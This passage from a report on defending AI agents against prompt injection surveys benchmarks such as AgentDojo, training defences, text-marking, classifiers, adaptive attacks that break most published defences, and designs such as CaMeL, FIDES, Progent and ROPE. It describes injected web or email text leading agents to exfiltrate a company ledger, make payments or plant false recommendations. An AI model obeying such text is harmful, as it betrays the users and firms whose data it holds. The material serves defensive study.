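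The proof requires at least one prompt above the threshold and a connected space of prompts, in which such gradual paths exist. A prompt exactly at the threshold may do little harm if the developer sets the threshold cautiously. To prove that clearly unsafe prompts remain, Bhatt and colleagues also assume that danger rises faster near the threshold than the wrapper can reduce it.

The result does not cover filters that reject a prompt outright, checks on the output, or human review, and an agent can use all three. Bhatt and colleagues extend it to chains of tools, but only if the whole chain leaves safe inputs unchanged. The office assistant's tools don't meet this condition, because they are supposed to turn a request into something else, such as a search result or a payment.

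These proofs concern text that is harmful in itself or that makes a model produce something harmful. The invoice payment is different because its legitimacy depends on a fact outside the text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem also covers a complete agent, since p describes what the whole system does with everything it can observe. If a genuine and a forged request look identical, a second model or a stricter filter cannot tell them apart by rereading the email. The system needs evidence that the attacker cannot fake, such as the director's signature.

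## Training models to resist manipulation and filtering what they read

A signature can show that the finance director approved an invoice, but it can't stop the office assistant from following instructions on a review page to email out the company's ledger. Developers train the model to ignore such instructions, and they mark or remove suspicious text before the model reads it. On standard tests, the best of these defences stop nearly every attack, but most do much worse when the attacker adapts to them.

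### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of the test results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent working tools in a simulated bank, travel service, Slack workspace or office. Each test pairs an ordinary request with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a text file where the attacker has added an instruction to send money to another account. A program then checks the simulated bank to see which payments the agent made.

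Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, used 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, while some other studies use a version with 949 cases. The benchmark reports the attack success rate as a share of cases, along with two measures of usefulness:

- Utility is the share of requests the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the same share when an injection is present.

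The utility scores reveal whether a low attack success rate comes from an agent that simply does less.

AgentDojo's injections have fixed wording, so a defence can score well just by recognising their phrasing. A defence can also score well because the model it is tested on already resists the attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the standard attack succeeded in only 0.3 percent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence tested on that model would have looked highly effective.

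### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The model is trained on examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, and it is rewarded for obeying the source with more authority. A model trained this way gives the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and treats web pages and other tool results as information with no authority. The harness still has to label each piece of text with its source.

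Writing style also affects whether a model treats text as the user's. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites research on models' internal states which found that models represent injected text in the user's style as user text, even inside a tool result. The more strongly the model represents the text as the user's, the more likely the attack is to succeed.

Training a model to resist injections from one source can also weaken its resistance to those from another. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions in text pasted by users. When an employee pastes a supplier's email into the chat, the supplier's words get the same authority as the employee's own.

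Some requests don't fit a strict ranking. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The agent has to follow instructions on the page to do the job, but it can't use the ranking to determine which items the user wrote.

### Preference training against injections

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. The training data starts as ordinary instructions, some with accompanying text. For example, the instruction might be to give a recipe for a named dish, with "omelette" as the text. SecAlign then inserts an unrelated instruction into the text, such as a question about the history of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer is a history of yoga.

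The training then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(good) / π₀(good)] − β log[π(bad) / π₀(bad)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, or the bad answer less likely. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22. Measuring both changes against the original model limits how far the trained model's other behaviour drifts.

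In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested the method on larger models and agents and found a serious flaw. SecAlign had always put the inserted instruction at the end of the text, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, that was often the user's own request. On AgentDojo, the utility of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 59.8 to 6.2 percent.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning instead. It also uses the original model's answers as the good and bad examples, so the training doesn't teach the model another system's writing style. With both changes, Llama's attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7 to 1.9 percent and its utility rose to 84.5 percent. Chen and colleagues cannot fully explain the rise in utility, which is specific to this model. On Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model, attack success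 fell from 26.7 to 2.2 percent and utility fell from 89.7 to 87.6 percent.

The trained model remains vulnerable to text optimised to attack it. On a test of ordinary instructions, an attack that used the model's internal calculations succeeded 98.1 percent of the time against the original Llama and 47.1 percent against the Meta-SecAlign version. The training also depends on the harness to identify which text to trust, and it did not help with forged permission in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails. *SecAlign* warns against relying on the method alone.

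### Marking untrusted text

Marking untrusted text requires no training. The harness puts delimiters around the text of a web page or email, or inserts special characters throughout it, and adds a standing instruction to treat marked text as data. The best-known version is Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024. A related technique, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it.

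In a paper promoting a rival defence, Ying and colleagues compared these defences using seven fixed attacks on AgentDojo. The table shows the results for the most effective attack and also includes a classifier from the company Protect AI.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 85.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.6% | 90.0% |
| Spotlighting | 0.3% | 62.5% |
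| Protect AI classifier | 3.6% | 40.0% |

Spotlighting stopped nearly all of these attacks, but the agent also failed at many more ordinary tasks. Prompt Sandwiching did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks, but it stopped fewer attacks. It can also fail completely on a weak model. Zhu and colleagues found that it raised the success rate of hijacking attempts against Qwen3-14B by about one percentage point, from 82 percent.

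Marking shows the model where untrusted text begins and ends, but it doesn't control what the model does with that text. If a page claims that the assistant must export the ledger before it can install an add-on, the marks don't reveal that the claim is false. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much either, because the attacker has presented the export as part of that request.

### Classifiers that screen content

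A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the harness removes the text or stops the task. Most of these classifiers are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks, and they need little enough compute to run on every page. Some systems instead use a model to cut the injection out and keep the rest of the page.

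False alarms are a serious problem because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight web pages per million. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pages. In a million pages, it will catch seven or eight injections and flag about 10,000 harmless pages. An assistant that reads 20 pages per task will lose at least one harmless page in 18 percent of its tasks.

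Real agents have lost even more utility. Ma and colleagues found that two classifiers, PIGuard and Protect AI's, reduced it by a quarter to a half on every model tested, because they removed harmless content that the agent needed. A company can raise the threshold to avoid this, but more attacks will get through. Changing the threshold doesn't help with attacks that read like ordinary business messages, such as the emails with forged permission that Meta's classifiers could not detect.

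Zhu and colleagues suggest screening the model's internal state instead of the text. They found that hijacked models were unusually uncertain about their next step, even though they followed the injection almost immediately. Their detector reads the model's internal values just before a tool call and can block the call, and it identified hijacked actions accurately on several open models. Companies that use a model through an API normally can't see those values, so only the model's developer could add this check.

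### The Attacker Moves Second

The strongest evidence against these defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the papers that proposed them had reported attack success rates close to zero, after testing mostly against fixed attacks or weak automated ones.

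Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which they tuned against each defence. All of them repeat the same loop: propose an attack, score the result, keep what works and try again. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it when they succeed.
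- Search attacks ask a model to rewrite the most successful attempts over many generations.
- Human red-teaming pays or invites people to find attacks by hand. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

The table gives the highest success rate reported for automated attacks against each defence. The tests differ, so the rates don't show which defence is best. Two of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

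| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | over 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on simulated injections | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on pairs of answers | 96% |
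| Protect AI | Classifier | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | over 90% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests the text with a hidden task | over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares | 95% |

The rates were much lower before adaptation, when AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against Meta-SecAlign.

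Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the suspicious text, and flags an injection if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the text it read probably caused them. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked, so keeping the defence secret helped a little.

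People did better than the automated attacks. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

Nasr and colleagues let the search attack see each classifier's confidence score, which would normally be private, and put no tight limit on computing power. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources it would take, so their results don't contradict a developer who claims only that attacks now require more resources. They also concede that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who wrote most of the injections found on live websites.

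### Newer adaptive tests

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo so that adaptive testing would take few enough resources for routine use. A model uses the results of earlier injections to infer the likely type of defence and write a new injection, repeating this six times per target. Its only feedback is each injection's success rate. Unlike Nasr's attackers, it is not given confidence scores, the identity of the defence or the user's upcoming request.

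Even this limited attacker exposed weaknesses that fixed attacks had missed. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, fixed attacks never got past PIGuard, but AutoDojo succeeded 28.0 percent of the time. Against Protect AI's classifier, AutoDojo succeeded 15.4 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for fixed attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, AutoDojo got past PIGuard only 4.6 percent of the time.

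The user's wording also mattered. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3 percent of cases when the request specified exactly what to do, and in 54.2 percent when the user left the action up to the content, as with the to-do list. In the second case, the injection could look like ordinary data. This is a problem for autonomous agents, because people use them to avoid spelling out each step.

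Some developers try to make the defence adapt as well. Ruan, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Handcrafted Security*, 2026) used a model to study failed runs and rewrite the agent's safeguards. This reduced the success rate of fixed indirect injections to 1.0 percent, but they tested adaptive attacks only from the user.

Some of the newest models are much harder to break. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attacks, including AutoDojo and their own AutoPI, on two current models in AgentDojo, neither with an added defence. On Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, a fixed injection broke 10.4 percent of scenarios and the strongest adaptive attack broke 84.1 percent. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed injection broke 4 of 97 scenarios, and no single adaptive attack broke more than 6, even with hundreds of attempts per scenario.

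The broadest version of AutoPI also needed more attempts on Haiku, about 8,000 for each scenario it broke, compared with roughly 750 on Qwen. An attacker who makes thousands of attempts against a hosted service risks being noticed. AutoPI also had the user's request in advance. But the same relatively small open model wrote its injections for both targets, and a more capable attacker might do better against Haiku. Damianakis and Psounis did not test the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

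### Why training has improved

The training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke exposed models to simple or previously collected attacks. Research on image classifiers had already shown that this kind of training fails against new attacks, and that models become more robust only when training keeps generating new attacks against them. The largest developers now train their models in a way that is closer to this.

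OpenAI's GPT-Red model learns to attack by playing against a defender, and Google rewards its automated attacker for discovering new techniques rather than new wordings. Variety in the attacks is important. GPT-Red settled on a narrow group of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. In another study cited by Damianakis and Psounis, training a model on attacks that followed two patterns made it more vulnerable to an unfamiliar kind, whose success rate rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

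Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash show how a test can miss a weakness for the same reason. An adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded in 40 percent of a set of tool-use scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, it succeeded in 64 percent. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but didn't concentrate on it. Damianakis and Psounis quote these rates without saying whether safeguards outside the model were on.

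### Attack rates that developers publish

Anthropic publishes separate attack success rates for browsing, coding and operating a computer. The table gives figures for two earlier models, taken from Anthropic's account of its browser defences and VentureBeat's report on the system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. "Safeguards" here means protections outside the model, such as classifiers.

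| Model and setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Off | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | On | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The browser figures are the share of all attacks that succeeded, while the computer-use figures are the chance that at least one attack has succeeded after a given number of attempts. The coding and computer-use results come from the same model, so a company can't assume that an agent safe in one setting is safe in another.

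Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports that the model's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, browser attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. This result may depend partly on safeguards in Anthropic's software. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2 percent.

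Anthropic ran its browser tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than tests by outsiders. Gray Swan, the security company behind the two public competitions, supplied a separate test in which the attacks' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. This is good evidence of improvement because the test was the same for both models. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Damianakis and Psounis's results are fully independent of Anthropic, but they are for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

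Outside researchers have also tested OpenAI's and Google's models, and their results show why rates from different tests are not comparable. In the Meta-SecAlign study, Chen and colleagues found that fixed attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 0.2 percent of AgentDojo cases but 52.6 percent of cases in SEP, a test of whether models can separate instructions from data. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3 and 74.6 percent, so a developer could truthfully publish a low or a high rate for the same model, depending on the test.

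### Whether a complete fix is possible

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. Damianakis and Psounis cite OpenAI's 2025 post about protecting its browser agent, Atlas, for the similar view that developers can contain the problem but are unlikely ever to eliminate it. They also cite the 2026 list of the top risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation. Prompt injection has topped the list since its first edition in 2023.

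The improvement in recent models doesn't refute this view. A developer can make successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out without showing that none remain, and any that remain are valuable to an attacker who wants a particular company's files. The attacks on older defences also don't show that every future model will be easy to break. Haiku 5.5 held up far better than Qwen3.6-35B against the same attack programs, which would be hard to explain if training made no difference.

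People disagree mainly about how far an agent's owner can rely on a low rate of successful attacks. For an assistant that only reads public pages, 2 percent after 15 attempts may be good enough. But if the assistant has access to the company's ledger and email, a determined attacker can make many more than 15 attempts, first on a public service and then on the assistant itself. The developers' own products reflect this difference, with training as the base layer and classifiers, limits on actions and requests for the user's confirmation added to it.

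## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Even if malicious pages sometimes fool its assistant, a company can limit the damage by putting ordinary code between the model and its tools to decide which actions go ahead. The code doesn't interpret web pages, so an attacker can't change its decisions by rewording a page. Most of these designs use information-flow control, in which the harness labels data by source and sensitivity, and the code enforces which labelled data may influence which action.

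### CaMeL on the add-on task

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models so that the one with tools never reads untrusted content. The other model, which has no tools, reads it instead. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, developed this idea into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning).

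Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to choose an accounting add-on, install it and email the reasons to the finance director. The planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but no web pages. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
director = contacts.find("finance director")
pages    = web.search("accounting add-ons for a small firm")
choice   = reader("Name the most suitable add-on", pages)
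reasons  = reader("Explain the choice briefly", pages)
installer.install(choice)
email.send(to=director, body=reasons)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When it reaches a line with "reader", it gives the pages to the second model and stores the answer under the name "choice" or "reasons". It never passes the answer to the planning model.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter attaches a record to each of these values of where it came from and who may read it. The director's address came from the company's contacts, and the name of the add-on came from the web. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, its inputs and their records, then allows or denies the call.

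Suppose one of the pages contains an instruction for AI assistants to email the company's ledger to an outside address. The second model may try to follow it, but it has no email tool, and the program never opens the ledger. The attacker can at most change the stored answers.

The records are necessary because an attack can succeed just by changing an answer. If the program had taken the director's address from an incoming email, an attacker could have substituted another address without adding a step to the program. Separating the two models would not stop this, but a policy can block the sending of company information to an address that came from an untrusted source.

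The add-on's name is harder to restrict, because it is supposed to come from the web. If the policy blocks names from the web, the assistant can't install anything it finds. Allowing them means a vendor can still use false reviews to get its add-on installed. The company could instead allow only add-ons on its own approved list, which someone would have to maintain.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Under CaMeL, untrusted content cannot add a step to the program, and no tool call runs unless it satisfies the policy. This holds even if the attacker completely controls the second model's answers. However, if the program branches, for example by installing an add-on only if its reviews are good, untrusted content can influence which branch runs.

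The guarantee holds only if the interpreter, the records and the policies are all correct. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL also trusts the user's request, including anything the employee has pasted into it, such as a supplier's email. They suggest screening the request first, but this would bring back a filter that attackers can try to evade.

They also note that CaMeL does not cover side channels, which reveal information indirectly. For example, if a program opens a certain website only when the ledger shows a loss, the website's owner can infer the loss from the visit.

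Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking benchmark, while an undefended agent completed 84 percent. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen little progress towards a robust solution to prompt injection in two and a half years, and that CaMeL changed this.

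CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. If the company requires a licence check before any installation and the program omits that check, the assistant may do all its research before the policy blocks the installation. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states and tests rules such as "no installation before a licence check" on every possible path. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planning model, which can repair the program. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe programs because it treats every loop as if it could stop or continue at any point.

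### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers.

Labels combine when data does. If R(x) is the set of people allowed to read document x, a summary of documents x and y has the readers

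R(summary) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

If the employee, the director and the accountant may read the ledger, and the director, the accountant and the auditor may read a tax file, only the director and the accountant may read a summary of both. A policy can then block any email that would send the summary to anyone else. A second policy can allow consequential actions, such as payments, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take them.

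The second policy, applied simply, would disable the assistant as soon as it read a web page, because everything the model decided afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents.

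FIDES can also restrict the form of that answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let it influence an action. For the add-on task, the isolated model could pick from eight approved add-ons, a choice that carries three bits. An attacker could steer the assistant to the worst of the eight, but not to a ninth add-on or an outside email address.

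The formal guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues chose not to block these indirect flows because blocking them would leave the agent able to do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading private data.

FIDES's developers tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They counted 152 successful attacks against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The table shows how much the protection reduced the agent's performance when nobody was attacking. In data-dependent tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

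| Environment | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, FIDES with policies | Share of tasks that are data dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The average across the four environments falls from 84 to 50 percent. The paper's headline claim, that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks, is relative to a simpler agent under the same policies, not to an unprotected one.

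Some of these failures come from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o. But many of the banking failures were intentional. The policy blocked the payment because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file that an attacker could have altered.

### Permission rules in Progent

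*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls tool calls with explicit permission rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. For the add-on task, the rules might allow web searches, installations from the company's catalogue and emails to the finance director. The system would then block a call that emailed the ledger to a stranger, because no rule allows it.

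Writing such rules for every request would take too long, so a model writes the first set from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker might influence these proposals, so a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules allow, the change takes effect automatically only when

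A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. Without approval, the agent can therefore lose permissions but never gain them.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even though the researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero. Only 6 percent of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer's workload is modest. But these changes are the hardest to judge, because the same email can create a legitimate need for a new permission and carry an attacker's request for one.

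Progent's guarantee also depends on correct and complete rules, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises because people find such rules hard to write. The paper also warns that an attacker's text could loosen the rules during an update, but this criticism seems to concern an earlier version without the approval step. Progent doesn't address attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as one that puts a false recommendation in a report.

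### Agents built for one job

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs, so that untrusted input cannot trigger any consequential action once the agent has read it. They describe six patterns:

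- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content.
- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the system then combines the answers.
- Dual LLM: this is Willison's division between a model with tools and a model that reads.
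- Code-then-execute: the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL.
- Context minimisation: the harness removes text that the model no longer needs, such as a customer's message after the model has turned it into a database query.

Map-reduce would suit part of the add-on task. A separate copy of the model could read each review and fill in fixed categories, such as price and ease of use, and ordinary code could add up the results. A malicious review could then praise its own product but not discredit the others. The fixed categories would exclude the invented measures used in agenda seeding, but also any real problem that nobody had thought to list, such as an add-on that corrupts tax codes.

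Their closest case to the add-on task is a coding agent that reads documentation and installs packages. In the safest design, an isolated model converts the documentation into a strict description of the available functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. This conversion probably removes any injection, but it also removes the explanations and examples that help a programmer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such losses in usefulness without measuring them. Costa and colleagues roughly measured them for plan-then-execute, because their simplest protected agent passed results between tools without reading them. With no attack and no policy checks, it completed 38.1 percent of the Slack tasks, compared with 93.3 percent for the unprotected agent.

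### Why open-ended research is the hard case

Fixed plans work when the agent can know in advance what it will have to do. Costa and colleagues define this formally. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's tools return data d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data, so that

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection runs over every possible d. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague meets this condition, because the steps are the same whatever the emails say. Researching add-ons does not, because the right next query depends on what the agent has just read.

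AgentDojo contains few tasks of this kind, which makes fixed plans look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to plan during the run. Costa and colleagues' shares imply that about 20 are data dependent. The counts may differ because a plan made in advance can handle a simple yes-or-no condition with a branch.

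Li and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, all of which require planning during the run. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. They also include helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction fails the task. Systems that depended on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness. Progent did too, because a larger set of tools made it harder to write accurate rules.

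Developers can make a plan more flexible by adding branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen. The planning model writes a complete program, with loops and branches, before it sees any screen. An isolated model then describes each screenshot, and the program checks that the screen is in the expected state before it clicks. Writing the branches in advance is plausible for a login form, which has only a few likely outcomes, but a web search can return almost anything.

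A research plan could instead contain a general loop in which the agent searches, reads the results, has the isolated model suggest a follow-up query, and searches again. This keeps most of the agent's usefulness, and a web page still can't make it send an email. But pages now determine the queries, so an attacker can lead the agent from one planted page to the next, as in agenda seeding. The attacker's false conclusion then reaches the user through the report that the agent is supposed to write.

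The loop can also leak private data. If the isolated model reads both the company's files and the web, a malicious page can contain instructions to put figures from the ledger into its next query. The search provider would then receive the figures, and the attacker might too if the agent opened a web address containing them. A company can prevent this by doing the web research in a separate run without access to its files. The employee would then have to supply any private details that matter to the choice, such as the firm's turnover, and accept that they might become public.

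### ROPE and trusted sources

A newer system, described in *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), tries to preserve flexibility by checking where values come from and leaving the order of steps open. It starts with a table of every tool that can change something outside the agent and the inputs that could cause harm. For a payment, the sensitive input is the recipient's account.

For each task, a model reads only the user's request and a few trusted facts, then chooses a rule for each sensitive input. The rule may require the value to appear in the request, in content from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in protected records such as a list of past payments. The agent can then read, search and revise its plan freely. When it tries to change something, ordinary code checks that each sensitive value appears in full in a source accepted by the rule for that value.

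Suppose the employee asks the assistant to choose an add-on from the list that the IT department emailed. ROPE accepts any name on the list, provided the mail system has verified the sender. If a web page recommends an add-on that isn't on the list, the assistant can read the page but can't install the add-on. Rewriting the page doesn't help the attacker because the check doesn't depend on the page's wording.

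Ma and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDyn. The table gives the results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini with no attack.

| Defence | What restricts the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 46.7% |
| ROPE | Permitted sources for sensitive values | 36.7% |
| DRIFT | A plan made from the request, with a model judging departures from it | 18.3% |
| PFI | Untrusted content hidden from the planning model | 15.0% |
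| Progent | Permission rules | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | A program written from the request | 0% |

Attacks succeeded 49.6 percent of the time against the undefended agent and 0.3 percent of the time with ROPE. Adaptive attacks barely raised the success rate against ROPE. On another model, Qwen3-235B, they raised the rate against DRIFT from 7.1 to 28.5 percent.

These results come from ROPE's own developers, several of whom also worked on AgentDyn. Part of ROPE's advantage came from using Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, to choose its rules. With three cheaper models in that role, ROPE completed only 20.0 to 23.3 percent of tasks, and the attack success rate rose to between 1.6 and 5.8 percent. ROPE did better using its default rules for every task than with any of the cheaper models, completing 25.0 percent of tasks with no successful attacks.

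ROPE's guarantee assumes that the platform identifies sources truthfully, that outsiders cannot alter the protected records and that the table omits no harmful input. Even then, it applies only to inputs whose permitted sources ROPE restricts. Across both benchmarks and all the models tested, 51 fixed attacks succeeded:

- In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel.
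- In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient.
- In 7, the user had left a sensitive choice entirely to content that an attacker could edit.

In one of the 21 cases, a user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a link to a suspicious website, and the agent did so. ROPE allowed the message because the user had named Alice as the recipient and the text of a message can be anything. The explanation that the office assistant emails to the finance director could too carry a malicious link.

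ROPE also blocks legitimate work. In another task, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it as the bill instructed. The account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment, as it would have blocked one to a forged account number. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE blocked something with no attack present, 83 failed because a legitimate value appeared only in text that an outsider could have written. The add-on task has the same problem if the employee names no trusted source, because everything the assistant knows about a new add-on may come from the open web.

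### Use in products

No developer of a mass-market agent appears to have announced that its product runs entirely on one of these designs. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to the coding agent OpenHands and to two common development kits, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, so developers could add Progent to existing agents without rebuilding them. However, the tests used simulated tasks.

Google has adopted part of this idea for its agent in Chrome. In December 2025, it described a second model that checks each proposed action and can veto it. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. Google credited the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspiration. However, a model still decides what to veto, so the check doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that CaMeL's coded policies do.

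The measured drawbacks help explain the slow adoption. A developer of a general assistant would have to label data from thousands of apps, write policies for their tools and accept that some ordinary requests will fail. An agent that only pays invoices needs far fewer labels and rules, so these designs are more practical for it.

### Sandboxes, network limits and short-lived credentials

Other controls limit what the agent's software can reach. A sandbox is an isolated environment where programs can use only the files and connections the operator allows. The office assistant could first install an add-on in a sandbox containing made-up accounts. If the add-on tried to copy the accounts to an outside server, the company would lose no real data.

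Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox for any agent that runs code. In their example of an agent that analyses company databases, the sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, but private data can still leave through permitted outputs such as charts. A sandbox also doesn't make an agent's outputs safe to use outside it. A deceived coding agent could add a malicious package to a program's list of requirements, and a developer might later install it outside the sandbox.

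Network limits restrict which outside servers the agent can contact. The strictest version blocks everything except a short list of addresses, and software outside the sandbox enforces the list so that the agent cannot change it. This works well for an agent that needs only the company's accounting service. But a research agent has to open unfamiliar websites, and every address it opens can carry data out. Data can leak even through a permitted site if the site lets anyone post and the attacker can read the posts.

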